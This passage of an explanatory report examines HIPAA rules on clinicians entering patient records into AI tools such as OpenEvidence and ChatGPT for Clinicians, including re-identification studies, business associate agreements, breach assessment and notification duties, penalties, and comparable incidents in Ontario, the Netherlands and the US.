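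Removing every listed identifier still leaves an account of a person, and language models are good at drawing inferences from such accounts. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a hospital's situation. Eric Oermann, a co-author, also led the *Nature Medicine* comparison that OpenEvidence disputed.

Researchers ran 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone through a standard program for removing identifiers. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who looks up every patient matching the predictions and picks one at random.

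At best, this attacker would name the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about one patient in 300. Always guessing the most common answer for each fact would work 0.0091% of the time, so the model made the attack about 37 times as effective. But if the 0.34% rate held elsewhere, an attacker with 100 such notes would most likely identify nobody.

The true risk could be lower, because Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a complete list of patients, which few outsiders would have. It could also be higher, because they used a small, old model and made the final pick at random. A current model could also search the web for an unusual job or accident mentioned in the note.

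Two studies outside medicine show how much web search can help AI models identify anonymous people. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews about work, based on real people with web pages about themselves. They removed the names and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the people. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Masking other names and places gave little extra protection. In a sample of interviews that models had identified before the masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% afterward. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), AI agents that searched the web identified 25% to 67% of the people behind a set of anonymous online profiles, and 70% to 90% of the names they gave were right.

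Those rates almost certainly overstate the danger to an ordinary patient. The people in Wen and Li's study had advertised themselves online, where a person's career is easier to find than a creatinine result. Patients who have been in the news are at greater risk. Palacios and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data, although the data contained no names or addresses.

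These studies do not make a properly cleaned note PHI again. HHS says that a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it knows of such studies, and that it need not assume every recipient has the skills to identify patients. The hospital would have actual knowledge if somebody told it that this recipient had a ready means of doing so. Expert Determination is more demanding because the expert has to consider what the recipient could do. The same note could therefore pass Safe Harbor and fail an expert's review, but the hospital has to satisfy only one of the two methods. HHS last reviewed this guidance in February 2025, before the 2026 studies appeared.

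### What Monument Health would have had to check

According to ICT&health's article, the physician entered more than 100 records, but that number alone does not show that any of them contained PHI. They could just as easily have been case descriptions like the one about methotrexate as pasted notes.

Records with only some identifiers removed would probably still count as PHI. If the physician left out every name but kept the admission dates, every entry would fail Safe Harbor. Monument Health could have concluded that no PHI was entered only if every entry passed or an expert found that the risk of identifying patients was very small. To meet Safe Harbor by hand, a physician would have to remove every identifier from more than 100 entries, and a single pasted paragraph with a dated blood test would make an entry fail.

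Monument Health's block on OpenEvidence suggests that it thought at least some of the entries were PHI, though a hospital might also block a tool as a precaution while it reviews what a physician entered. If some entries were PHI and no valid BAA covered them, whether Monument Health had to report a breach would still depend partly on the type of identifier, because an admission date alone exposes a patient far less than a full name does.

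## Who can agree to share patient information with an AI company

If some of the physician's entries were protected health information (PHI), Monument Health needed a legal basis for sharing them with an outside company. That basis is normally a business associate agreement (BAA), which OpenEvidence offers online to individual clinicians. MaineHealth tells its staff that an agreement accepted by an individual clinician does not cover MaineHealth's data. MaineHealth is probably right about the doctors it employs, but the argument is much weaker for doctors who run their own practices.

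### Business associates

A business associate is an outside person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on behalf of a covered entity. NIST's glossary entry *business associate* lists qualifying functions, including data analysis, quality assurance, billing and claims processing. Some professional services also count if they involve PHI. *Business Associate Liability Under HIPAA*, a guide by the law firm FBT Gibbons, lists nine, including accounting and consulting.

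A company's work determines whether it is a business associate. A billing firm that handles a hospital's records without a BAA is still a business associate, and both the firm and the hospital are breaking the rules.

Lathrop GPM's *Flowchart How to Identify a Business Associate* (2024) turns the definition into yes-or-no questions, which can be applied to an employed doctor who pastes an admission note into OpenEvidence. The company arguably provides a service to the hospital, since it helps the hospital's staff treat patients. That service involves the hospital's PHI once the note arrives. The company is not part of the hospital's workforce. It is also not a health care provider that receives the PHI solely for treatment, because OpenEvidence (2025) states in its terms of use that it is not a health care provider. On those answers, OpenEvidence is a business associate, and the hospital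 needs a BAA.

The first answer is open to dispute, because a hospital that never asked for OpenEvidence could argue that the company was serving the doctor rather than the hospital. But this wouldn't help the hospital much. If OpenEvidence is not its business associate, OpenEvidence is an outsider that has the hospital's records, and the hospital needs some other permission under HIPAA for the disclosure.

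### What the agreement must contain

Under section 164.502(e), reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a covered entity may share protected health information with a business associate if it "obtains satisfactory assurance" that the associate will safeguard the information. The assurance must be in writing, according to UT Health San Antonio's summary of the rule. An online form can meet that requirement, so the agreement isn't invalid on the grounds alone that a doctor clicked a button.

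Section 164.504(e), which appears in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers the contents. The contract must establish what the business associate may and must do with PHI, and must let the covered entity end the contract if the business associate violates an important term. It must also oblige the business associate to:

- use and disclose PHI only as the contract allows or the law requires
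- protect it with appropriate safeguards, and follow the security rule for electronic PHI
- report to the covered entity any use or disclosure that the contract does not allow, including breaches
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions
- help the covered entity give patients access to their records, correct them and account for disclosures
- follow the privacy rule when it carries out one of the covered entity's own duties under that rule
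- open its practices and records to HHS
- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible

Several of these duties are owed to the covered entity, so it matters whether the hospital or the doctor signed the agreement. If an intruder copied a week of queries from OpenEvidence, the company would report this to the hospital under an institutional agreement, and the hospital's privacy office could start working out which patients to tell. Under an individual agreement, the company would report it to the doctor, who may have changed jobs or may ignore emails from websites, so the hospital might never find out.

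The contract also limits what the company can do with PHI. A covered entity may share PHI with a business associate to get help with the covered entity's work, but FBT Gibbons notes that the business associate may not use it for independent purposes, apart from its own management and administration. A business associate may remove the identifiers and keep the resulting data only if the BAA allows that. OpenEvidence's general terms let it sell non-personal data drawn from users' prompts, so a de-identification clause could be worth a lot to the company. A hospital's lawyers can try to negotiate that clause, but a doctor who signs up individually has to accept the terms as written or not use the service.

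OpenEvidence's general terms and a BAA may also conflict over deletion. The terms give the company a perpetual licence over what users submit, whereas a BAA must require it to return or destroy PHI when the agreement ends, if it can. A BAA would normally take priority, but the "complete agreement" clause in OpenEvidence's terms combines the two documents without specifying which one does.

### The "HIPAA compliant" label

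OpenEvidence's *Trust Center*, a web page about the company's security, claims full compliance with HIPAA. It lists encryption of data in transit, a yearly test in which outsiders try to break in, and SOC 2 Type 2, an audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. HHS does not certify products as HIPAA compliant, so the claim is the company's own assessment.

Even if the description is accurate, it covers only the company's side of the exchange. Suppose two doctors paste similar notes into OpenEvidence. One owns her practice and has accepted the BAA for it, while the other works for a hospital that hasn't signed one. The first disclosure is probably lawful and the second probably isn't, even though both sets of notes go to the same servers under the same encryption.

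A signed business associate agreement (BAA) is necessary for most sharing of protected health information (PHI) with a business associate, but it doesn't guarantee that the business associate follows it or that the sender had the right to share the PHI. The label "HIPAA compliant" makes this easy to miss. Paubox, which sells email software to health care organisations, makes this mistake when it says that OpenEvidence signs a BAA "and is therefore HIPAA compliant".

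A valid business associate agreement doesn't make every entry lawful. HIPAA generally requires a covered entity to disclose only the minimum necessary for the purpose. Disclosures to another health care provider for treatment are exempt, but OpenEvidence is not a provider. A doctor who pastes in a whole admission note to ask about a dose that depends on three values has probably sent too much.

The label may not apply to everything the company sells. OpenEvidence's (2024) terms for software developers prohibited all protected health information. A hospital that built its own application under those terms would not have been allowed to send patient records through it, even if a doctor covered by a valid business associate agreement could enter them on the website.

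### What a doctor accepts online

Under OpenEvidence's terms of May 2025, the business associate agreement (BAA) applies to a user who is a covered entity and chooses to send protected health information. A dermatologist with her own practice is normally a covered entity, but a doctor who works only as a hospital employee generally isn't. Read literally, the clause may therefore never give the employed doctor a BAA.

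Every user also promises that they have the "right, authority, and capacity" to agree to the terms. The company checks each user's NPI, but even a first-year trainee can have one, and it doesn't authorize its holder to sign contracts for an employer.

The requirement that the employer consent to any sharing of protected health information counts against a doctor relying on the individual agreement alone. If the doctor's acceptance were enough to bind the hospital, there would be little reason to require the hospital's consent separately.

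A hospital's lawyers would probably contest OpenEvidence's commercial terms. The company limits its total liability to $100. Users must cover its losses, including legal fees, if their use of the service leads to a claim against it, and they have one year to bring a claim against the company. OpenEvidence can change the terms at any time, and anyone who keeps using the service accepts the changes. A separate BAA could soften some of these terms.

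Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, is more explicit about whom its individual agreement covers. Its BAA is with the health care provider who accepted its terms of service. It applies only to PHI about that provider's patients, which Doximity handles for the provider "as a Covered Entity". An employed doctor treats people as part of the hospital's workforce, even if she calls them her patients. If OpenEvidence's BAA follows the same model, it covers a doctor who owns a practice but probably not one who is an employee.

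### The hospital's argument

MaineHealth gives its staff the conclusion without the reasoning. The argument behind it is presumably something like this:

1. The hospital is the covered entity responsible for the PHI in its records.
2. A physician whom it employs belongs to its workforce and acts for it when treating its patients.
3. A workforce member cannot make a contract for the hospital without authority to do so.
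4. So when an employed physician without that authority accepts an individual agreement, the hospital has not obtained the assurance that section 164.502(e) requires, and the agreement does not cover its records.

The first premise is sound for a hospital's own EHR, but the same facts can be recorded in two places. An independent cardiologist who sees a patient in the hospital may also document the visit in his own practice's records. His practice is responsible for that copy, and the hospital has no say over which business associates the practice uses for it.

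The second premise is false for that cardiologist, because he isn't part of the hospital's workforce. The hospital can give him PHI for treatment without a BAA. If he has accepted OpenEvidence's BAA for his practice, he can plausibly argue that it covers questions about patients he is treating, even when he reads the details from the hospital's screen. His argument would be much weaker for patients he isn't treating. The hospital could still forbid him to enter details from its EHR into OpenEvidence as a condition of access. If he did it anyway, he would break the hospital's rules but not necessarily HIPAA.

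The two kinds of agreement are mostly the same for a doctor who is the sole owner of a practice, because she signs for the practice and her click binds it. In a group of twelve partners, whether one partner's click binds the group depends on what the partners have agreed about who may sign contracts.

Many doctors fall into more than one of these categories. Suppose a family physician owns a clinic and also works one day a week as an employee of the local hospital. She uses the same OpenEvidence account and sees the same screen in both places. Her individual agreement probably covers what she enters at the clinic but not what she enters at the hospital.

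The third premise is agency law, which governs when one person can bind another. An employee can bind an employer with actual authority, which the employer has given, or with apparent authority, which exists when the employer's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the employee may sign. The employee's own assurance isn't enough, so a doctor's promise of authority under OpenEvidence's terms doesn't by itself bind the employer.

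A hospital could weaken its position, however. If its chief medical officer emailed all staff urging them to create OpenEvidence accounts and accept the BAA, the company could reasonably argue that the staff had authority to do so. A hospital might also adopt an agreement after the fact if it learned of the agreement and continued to accept the benefits. Silence about a popular website would be much weaker evidence. Nothing in ICT&health's account suggests that Monument Health encouraged the physician to accept anything.

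So the argument holds for the many American doctors employed by hospitals that have neither signed an agreement nor encouraged anyone else to sign one.

### Sharing for treatment

A doctor might object that HIPAA already lets covered entities share protected health information for treatment without the patient's signature, and that looking up a drug is part of treatment. On this view, the business associate agreement is unnecessary, so it doesn't matter who can accept it.

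The exception that removes the need for a BAA covers disclosures made to a health care provider about the patient's treatment. Lathrop GPM's flowchart puts both conditions in the same question. A hospital doctor can therefore telephone a kidney specialist in another state, describe the patient by name and ask for advice without anyone signing anything. The exception does not cover disclosures to OpenEvidence, which meets at most the second condition.

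OpenEvidence could hardly claim to be a health care provider, which would be the easiest way to receive patient information without a business associate agreement (BAA), because it says in its terms that it does not give medical advice, diagnosis or treatment and that its content is educational. Those clauses presumably protect it from malpractice claims.

HIPAA permits a doctor to disclose PHI for the hospital's own treatment of a patient, even if the recipient isn't a provider. But the hospital must still meet the separate conditions for using a business associate. Hospitals may also disclose PHI to get paid, for example, and they still need BAAs with their billing companies. The treatment purpose would be enough on its own only if OpenEvidence were not acting on the hospital's behalf at all, and a company that takes in a hospital's records to help its staff make treatment decisions probably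 is.

### OpenAI's offer to individual clinicians

Like OpenEvidence, OpenAI approaches doctors directly. On 22 April 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot that can search medical evidence, write letters to insurers and summarise patient records. Aguilar (2026) reported in a STAT newsletter, *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI*, that users need an NPI and that OpenAI offers to sign agreements that allow use with patient data.

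OpenAI described the intended users as individual clinicians whose hospitals or clinics "don't yet offer a centralized AI tool". These clinicians' authority to sign agreements is the most doubtful, because a hospital that has not chosen an AI tool has probably not given its doctors permission to sign for one. The product makes more sense for a doctor in a small practice who can sign on the practice's behalf.

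OpenAI's documents for health care customers address authority more directly, though they may not govern the clinicians' product. OpenAI's *HIPAA guide* lets a customer handle the PHI of several covered entities if it has all the necessary permissions and approvals, including from those organisations. A doctor who works at a clinic on Monday and a hospital on Thursday would need the hospital's approval to enter its patients' PHI.

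The same guide makes customers responsible for monitoring their users and backing up PHI. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, a contract that also binds the customer to a BAA, bars customers from sending PHI through third-party services, or through connections for outside software that don't meet OpenAI's conditions on data retention. A hospital's IT department can manage these rules, but they are a lot to ask of one employed doctor.

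### The Oregon settlement and the cloud guidance

The closest federal precedent is probably a July 2016 settlement, made before the current AI tools existed. Oregon Health & Science University, which runs a teaching hospital in Portland, agreed to pay HHS $2.7 million and follow a three-year corrective plan. HHS began investigating after the university reported several breaches, including two involving unencrypted laptops and one involving a stolen thumb drive. Investigators found that the university had also stored the protected health information (PHI) of more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without a business associate agreement (BAA).

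Trainee doctors kept shared spreadsheets of their patients on Google's online services so that colleagues would know who was in hospital and why. Although the spreadsheets were for work and Google was a reputable company, HHS found a significant risk of harm to 1,361 of the patients because their diagnoses were sensitive.

Monument Health may have faced a situation much like Oregon's, in which staff adopted a free and useful service themselves and there was no intruder. But the size of Oregon's payment is a poor guide to what Monument Health could owe, because Oregon had also lost unencrypted devices and HHS faulted its security more broadly. Oregon also settled, so no court ruled on HHS's reading of the law.

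In October 2016, HHS clarified in guidance on cloud computing that a cloud company that stores electronic PHI for a covered entity is a business associate, even if the data is encrypted and the company has no key. A covered entity that uses such a company without a BAA violates HIPAA. Since a company that only stores files it can't read needs a BAA, one that processes the text of a patient's note to answer a question presumably does too.

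Under the guidance, a company that discovers it has unknowingly received PHI must either put a proper agreement in place or securely return or destroy the data. It may have a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days. OpenEvidence would have trouble arguing that it didn't expect PHI, because it invites covered entities to send PHI under its BAA.

There is less federal policy on AI tools specifically. In the discussion accompanying its January 2025 proposal to revise the security rule, HHS said it expected organisations to include AI tools that handle PHI in their risk assessments. That doesn't settle whether an employed doctor can accept a BAA. HHS also doesn't seem to have announced a settlement over a clinician who entered records into an AI tool, so for now hospitals have to reason from the general rules and from cases like Oregon's.

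### Whether MaineHealth's position still holds

In its undated notice, MaineHealth promises to tell staff if it reaches an agreement with OpenEvidence. It may have reached one since.

In December, the company offered everyone free deployments with an institutional BAA. MaineHealth's objection was to the terms, so the offer resolves it only if they have improved. Pennic's account of the offer doesn't include the terms.

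MaineHealth's legal point doesn't depend on whether the negotiations led to an institutional agreement. If they did, its records would be covered because MaineHealth itself agreed, and the agreements its doctors accepted earlier would still not have bound it.

### Monument Health's contract

Monument Health's contractual position is unknown, and so is the physician's employment status.

An agreement between Monument Health and OpenEvidence seems the least likely possibility. According to *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* in Becker's Hospital Review, OpenEvidence described its deal with Mount Sinai in New York, announced on 31 March 2026, as its first enterprise deal with a health system. Monument Health could have signed a business associate agreement (BAA) without an enterprise deal, or made its own enterprise deal later in the year. But if it had a BAA, most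 of the physician's entries would probably have been lawful, and blocking the tool over patient data would be harder to explain.

The physician may well have accepted an individual agreement, perhaps without noticing, because the 2025 terms treated use of the service as acceptance. That agreement might have made the entries lawful for an independent physician, but it probably made no difference for an employee of a health system that had signed nothing, which would mean HIPAA did not permit the disclosure to OpenEvidence of any PHI the physician entered.

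## When an unauthorised entry becomes a reportable breach

If a doctor enters protected health information into an AI tool and no valid business associate agreement covers it, HIPAA presumes a breach. The hospital must notify the patients unless one of three exceptions applies or it can show that the information probably was not compromised. Hospitals usually decide this in private, and two careful privacy officers could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

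### What counts as a breach

The HIPAA regulation *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2009) defines a breach in section 164.402 as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI in a way that the privacy rule does not permit and that compromises the PHI's security or privacy.

The duty to notify applies only to "unsecured" PHI, which means PHI that an unauthorised person could read. Encryption normally exempts PHI from this duty, but not PHI in a question typed into an AI tool, because the company's software has to process the question as readable text.

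A policy violation differs from a breach because it depends on the hospital's own rules. If a hospital bans an AI tool and a doctor asks it a general question about methotrexate, the doctor has broken the policy without disclosing any PHI. A hospital with no AI policy can still have a breach. The same entry can also be both, for example at MaineHealth, which makes users acknowledge its warning about PHI before they continue to OpenEvidence. An employee who then pasted in a patient's chart would break the hospital's rule and probably HIPAA too.

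"Security incident" is a term from HIPAA's security rule, and it includes failed attempts. Someone who tries to guess a nurse's password and gives up has caused a security incident but not a breach.

A breach does not require a hack. In 2026, UCLA Health, a Los Angeles hospital system, notified patients that their information had gone to an outside health care provider in a way that was inconsistent with the hospital system's HIPAA policies, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Data Breaches Announced by Loma Linda University Health & UCLA Health*. The disclosures went on for almost 16 months. In the Netherlands, where the legal definition of a breach is different, only 2,428 of the 39,407 data breaches that organisations reported in 2025, about 6%, came from cyberattacks, according to *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*, the yearly report of the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

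### The three exceptions

One exception protects workforce members who acquire, access or use PHI unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority, such as a nurse who opens the wrong patient's chart and closes it again. A doctor who pastes a note into an AI tool normally does so intentionally, and also discloses the note to an outside company. The exception does not cover disclosures.

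Another exception covers inadvertent disclosures between two people authorised to access PHI at the same organisation, such as an email about a patient sent to the wrong colleague. An AI company's staff are not authorised to access PHI at the hospital.

The remaining exception is more promising. It applies if the hospital believes in good faith that the unauthorised recipient "would not reasonably have been able to retain such information". A hospital could rely on it if a receptionist handed someone the wrong discharge papers and took them straight back. It might make the same argument about an AI tool that discards each question immediately after answering it. The argument fails if the tool shows users their old questions, because the company must have stored them.

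### The presumption and the four factors

If no exception applies, the hospital can avoid notification only by demonstrating a "low probability" that someone has compromised the PHI. Its risk assessment must consider at least these four factors:

- the nature and extent of the PHI, including the types of identifier and the likelihood that someone could identify the patients
- the unauthorised person who used the PHI or received it
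- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the PHI
- how far the hospital has mitigated the risk

The hospital bears the burden of proof, so gaps in the evidence count against it. If the AI company doesn't answer a request for deletion, the hospital can't assume that the company deleted anything.

Under HHS's original 2009 rule, the test was whether the incident posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. Since 2013, the test has been based on what happened to the information, so a hospital can no longer settle the matter by arguing that a reputable software company is unlikely to harm the patient. But the rule doesn't quantify "low probability" or define "compromised".

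### One hospital, two assessments

Suppose a doctor employed by a hypothetical hospital pastes text about 120 patients into an AI tool over eight months. The hospital has no BAA with the vendor, and the doctor has no authority to accept one on its behalf.

In one version, the doctor pastes in full admission notes, with names and record numbers. The vendor keeps all queries and won't rule out using them to train its models. In the other, the doctor trims each note to an age, a diagnosis, a list of drugs and an admission date, which is enough to make the text PHI. When the hospital complains, the vendor deletes the queries and confirms the deletion in writing.

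| Factor | Full notes that the vendor keeps | Trimmed notes that the vendor deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the PHI | Every entry names the patient and gives a diagnosis | An outsider would need other information, such as a list of admissions, to identify most patients |
| Recipient | A company with no agreement to protect this hospital's PHI | The same company |
| Acquired or viewed | The vendor has the text, and its staff can open it | The vendor had the text for up to eight months, but its logs show that no employee opened it |
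| Mitigation | None so far | The vendor confirms that it has deleted the queries and backups and did not train on them |
| Likely result | Notify all 120 patients | Probably no duty to notify |

The full notes are easy to assess because the hospital has almost nothing to rebut the presumption of a breach. It could reasonably skip the assessment and start sending notification letters.

With the trimmed notes, the result depends on several judgements. One factor is whether someone "acquired or viewed" the PHI. The company acquired the text even if no employee read it, so a strict privacy officer would count this factor against the hospital in both versions. A more lenient one would give weight to the access logs, reasoning that software processed the text and no person learned anything from it.

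The recipient's identity also supports arguments on both sides. An AI company that signs BAAs with other customers has staff and systems for protecting PHI, so misuse is less likely than if the notes had gone to a stranger. But those agreements don't oblige it to protect this hospital's patients. UCLA Health notified people even though its information went to another health care provider, which would normally have its own duties under HIPAA.

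The reliability of a letter confirming deletion depends on how well the vendor knows its own systems. The vendor may have copied queries into error logs or passed them to a subcontractor. If it used them for training, deleting the original text would not remove whatever the model had learned from it. The hospital has to decide how much of this to ask about and whether the answers are credible.

The hospital also need not reach the same conclusion about all 120 entries. For example, if the doctor left a daughter's full name in three of the trimmed notes, and a fourth described an illness reported in the local newspaper, the hospital could decide to notify those four patients and not the other 116.

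The full-notes version becomes a harder case if the vendor promptly deleted the notes, which included names. Some hospitals would then conclude that the risk was low. Notifying the patients still seems safer, because the company held their names and diagnoses for months and the hospital would have to prove that nothing happened in that time.

Hospitals also have a reason to conclude that an entry was not a reportable breach, since notifying 120 patients is embarrassing and may prompt complaints. The hospital's burden of proof is a partial safeguard, and HHS can ask to see the assessment. In November 2019, HHS announced that Sentara Hospitals, in Virginia and North Carolina, would pay $2.175 million after a mailing error sent 577 patients' information to the wrong addresses. Sentara had reported only eight of the 577 patients because it wrongly believed that a disclosure without a diagnosis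 or other medical details was not a breach.

### Who must be told, and when

The hospital must notify each affected patient "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. A hospital that has its list of patients ready after two weeks shouldn't wait for the deadline.

Under the eCFR text, a hospital is treated as discovering a breach on the first day that any workforce member or agent, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a nurse realises in March that a doctor is pasting charts into an unapproved tool, but the privacy office doesn't hear of it until September, the hospital's deadline for reporting the breach probably passed in May.

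The letter must explain in plain language what happened and when, what types of information the breach involved, how patients can protect themselves, what the hospital is doing about it and whom to contact. The hospital sends it by first-class post, or by email if the patient has agreed. If a patient has died and the hospital has an address for the next of kin or personal representative, it sends the letter to them.

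A breach involving more than 500 residents of one state also requires notice to prominent media outlets there. The timing of the report to HHS depends on the number of patients:

- For 500 or more, the hospital reports to HHS when it notifies the patients. The statute requires the report "immediately", which HHS interpreted to mean at the same time as the letters, according to its commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*.
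- For fewer than 500, the hospital keeps a log and reports to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year in which it discovered the breach.

Monument Health had found the physician's entries by 6 November 2026, when ICT&health's article appeared. If the entries were a breach affecting about 100 patients, Monument Health would have to send letters to those patients by 5 January 2027 at the latest, and earlier if it found the entries before the article appeared. The report to HHS would be due by 1 March 2027. If the physician was independent, the duty to notify might fall on the physician's own practice instead.

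Even after that report, the incident may never appear on the federal government's public list of breaches. Congress required HHS to publish only breaches affecting more than 500 people, according to the Federal Register's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009). Monument Health's absence from the list therefore doesn't show whether it reported a breach.

A small breach can still become public in other ways. A patient may show the letter to a reporter. If the hospital has out-of-date contact details for ten or more patients, which would not be surprising among 120, it must either post a notice on its home page for 90 days or place one in major local media.

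### State law and penalties

South Dakota's breach law, in force since 2018, covers a person's name combined with health information. It requires notice to affected residents within 60 days, and to the state's attorney general if more than 250 residents are affected. Wyoming's law also covers names combined with medical information. It requires notice without unreasonable delay, but only if the incident has caused a resident loss or injury, or the organisation reasonably believes it will.

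Both states treat a hospital that properly notifies their residents under HIPAA as having complied with state law. If Monument Health sent HIPAA letters to about 100 patients, the state laws would probably require very little more.

Federal fines depend mostly on what the organisation knew and how it responded. HHS adjusts the amounts for inflation. These are the figures it set in August 2024, with the lower yearly caps that it has chosen to apply since 2019:

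| Hospital's conduct | Minimum fine per violation | Yearly cap for identical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the violation and could not reasonably have known | $141 | $35,581 |
| Knew or should have known, but without wilful neglect | $1,424 | $142,355 |
| Wilful neglect that it corrected within 30 days | $14,232 | $355,808 |
| Wilful neglect that it did not correct within 30 days | $71,162 | $2,134,831 |

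If HHS counted each of the invented hospital's 120 patients as one violation, all in one year, the fine would be at least $16,920 in the lowest tier. In the next tier, the minimum fines would add up to more than the yearly cap of $142,355. Fines on this scale are unlikely for a single doctor's entries, because HHS closes most cases with corrective steps or advice. A hospital that found the first entries and then ignored similar ones by other doctors would be in a much worse position, since that could look like wilful neglect. Failing to notify patients is a separate violation.

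The AI company may also be liable. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that business associates can face civil and criminal penalties of their own.

### An Ontario hospital and a Dutch medical practice

Regulators in Canada and the Netherlands have published documents about similar incidents. The Canadian document, a letter to a hospital, is much more detailed. The AI Incident Database reproduces it as the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

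On 23 September 2024, liver specialists at the hospital held an online meeting about their patients. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded it. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 but whose personal email address was still on the invitation. He had installed Otter.ai in September 2024, and the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician himself did not attend.

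Afterwards, the tool emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. The hospital told all 65 recipients to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had done so or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The commissioner's office found this step inadequate because the hospital, as the organisation responsible for the information, should have asked Otter.ai itself. The office told the hospital to do so and to change its breach procedure accordingly. An American hospital would have the same problem with a doctor's individual account. If it leaves the deletion request to the doctor, it may have no evidence of mitigation for its risk assessment.

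HIPAA's exception for colleagues might have covered the doctors who received the email, since most had attended the meeting. It would not have covered the copy held by Otter.ai or the one sent to the former physician. The hospital wrote to five patients on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting. Two had died, so it sent one letter to an estate trustee and filed the other in the patient's record. If the hospital learned of the recording on the day of the meeting, as the automatic email suggests, it would have missed HIPAA's deadline by 25 days.

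The Dutch case is closer to Monument Health's, but the public account is short. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), a press release from the Dutch authority, reports that an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot, against the practice's rules. The press release does not name the practice or give the number of patients. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) identifies the employee as a doctor's assistant and the tool as based on ChatGPT. It also quotes a spokeswoman for the authority, who warned that "once that information is in the system, you no longer have control of it".

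The Dutch authority considers it a data breach when an employee enters personal data against the employer's rules, but not when the employer's policy allows the entry. It says that the permitted practice is often illegal anyway. HIPAA doesn't make this distinction. A US hospital that told its doctors to paste charts into a tool without a BAA would have both an unlawful disclosure and a presumed breach.

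European law normally requires an organisation to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. There is no separate yearly schedule for breaches involving fewer than 500 people. A Dutch hospital in Monument Health's position would probably have had to report within 72 hours, while Monument Health could have several months.

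### American notices that involve an AI tool

The nearest American comparison is an incident at Loma Linda University Health, a hospital system in California. On 25 May 2026, during an approved research study, someone accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform. The file may have included medical record numbers, dates of birth and limited clinical details about orthopaedic care. Loma Linda University Health (2026) posted a notice on 27 July without naming the platform. The HIPAA Journal found no public figure for the number of patients involved.

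The Loma Linda case falls between the two hypothetical ones. The notice doesn't list names among the information involved. The hospital system asked the platform to delete the file, but the notice doesn't report that the platform did so. Loma Linda's decision to notify is weak evidence of what the law required, since hospitals can notify out of caution, but it suggests that at least one privacy office would not rely on a deletion request alone.

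The notice's reference number begins with 260528, which looks like the date 28 May 2026. If that was the day of discovery, Loma Linda posted its notice on the 60th day.

In November 2025, a Hawaii State Hospital employee who was reformatting a personnel file uploaded a colleague's name, address, telephone number, birth date and Social Security number to ChatGPT. She then emailed the result without encryption. Employment records are not PHI, so this was a breach under state law, which requires a report to the legislature. The hospital's *Report of Security Breach* (2025) is therefore public even though it concerns one person's data, while under federal law a breach involving 100 patients can stay off the public list.

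More such incidents have almost certainly occurred. A hospital that finds a few dozen entries may write to the patients and add a line to its yearly report without publishing anything. Even a published notice may leave the tool unidentified, as Loma Linda's did.

### Telling patients about AI in their care

Patients learn from a breach letter that their information went somewhere it should not have. Whether doctors should tell patients about their use of AI is a separate question, which arises even when every disclosure is lawful. If a doctor entered a patient's full history into an AI tool under a valid BAA and followed its advice, HIPAA would not require anyone to tell the patient.

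In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 72% considered it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, August 2026). The share who wanted to be told was 81% for making a diagnosis, 72% for taking notes during an appointment and 56% for scheduling one. Pew did not ask about looking up medical literature, so the survey doesn't show how patients would feel about a doctor who asks OpenEvidence a general question.

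In a Pew survey, only 16% of respondents thought a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 46% were unsure. In *Disclosure Without Control*, Ashoo (2026) contrasts this with the American Medical Association's finding that about four in five physicians use AI. Ashoo, a physician, acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because a doctor can use AI to summarise research without a patient noticing or regarding it as part of their own care. Pew also found that 63% of adults wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care.

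No national law requires doctors to disclose every use of AI, according to Ashoo. Texas requires providers to disclose AI they use in relation to a health care service or treatment. California requires disclosure for certain AI-generated messages to patients, but not if a licensed provider has reviewed the message. Ontario's privacy commissioner says AI note-takers generally require patients' consent, according to the Canadian law firm BLG (2026).

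## What blocking an AI tool prevents and what it costs

A block prevents people from using an AI tool on the computers and networks a hospital controls. It stops harmless questions as well as those that contain protected health information (PHI). Whether the block is worthwhile depends on how many questions contain PHI, whether a milder measure would stop those questions, and what doctors use instead.

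### Blocks, bans and withdrawals

A written ban applies to staff wherever they work, but it is effective only if they know about it and obey it. A block works even on staff who have never read the policy. A hospital can use either without the other, but if it blocks a website without explaining why, doctors may assume the website is down.

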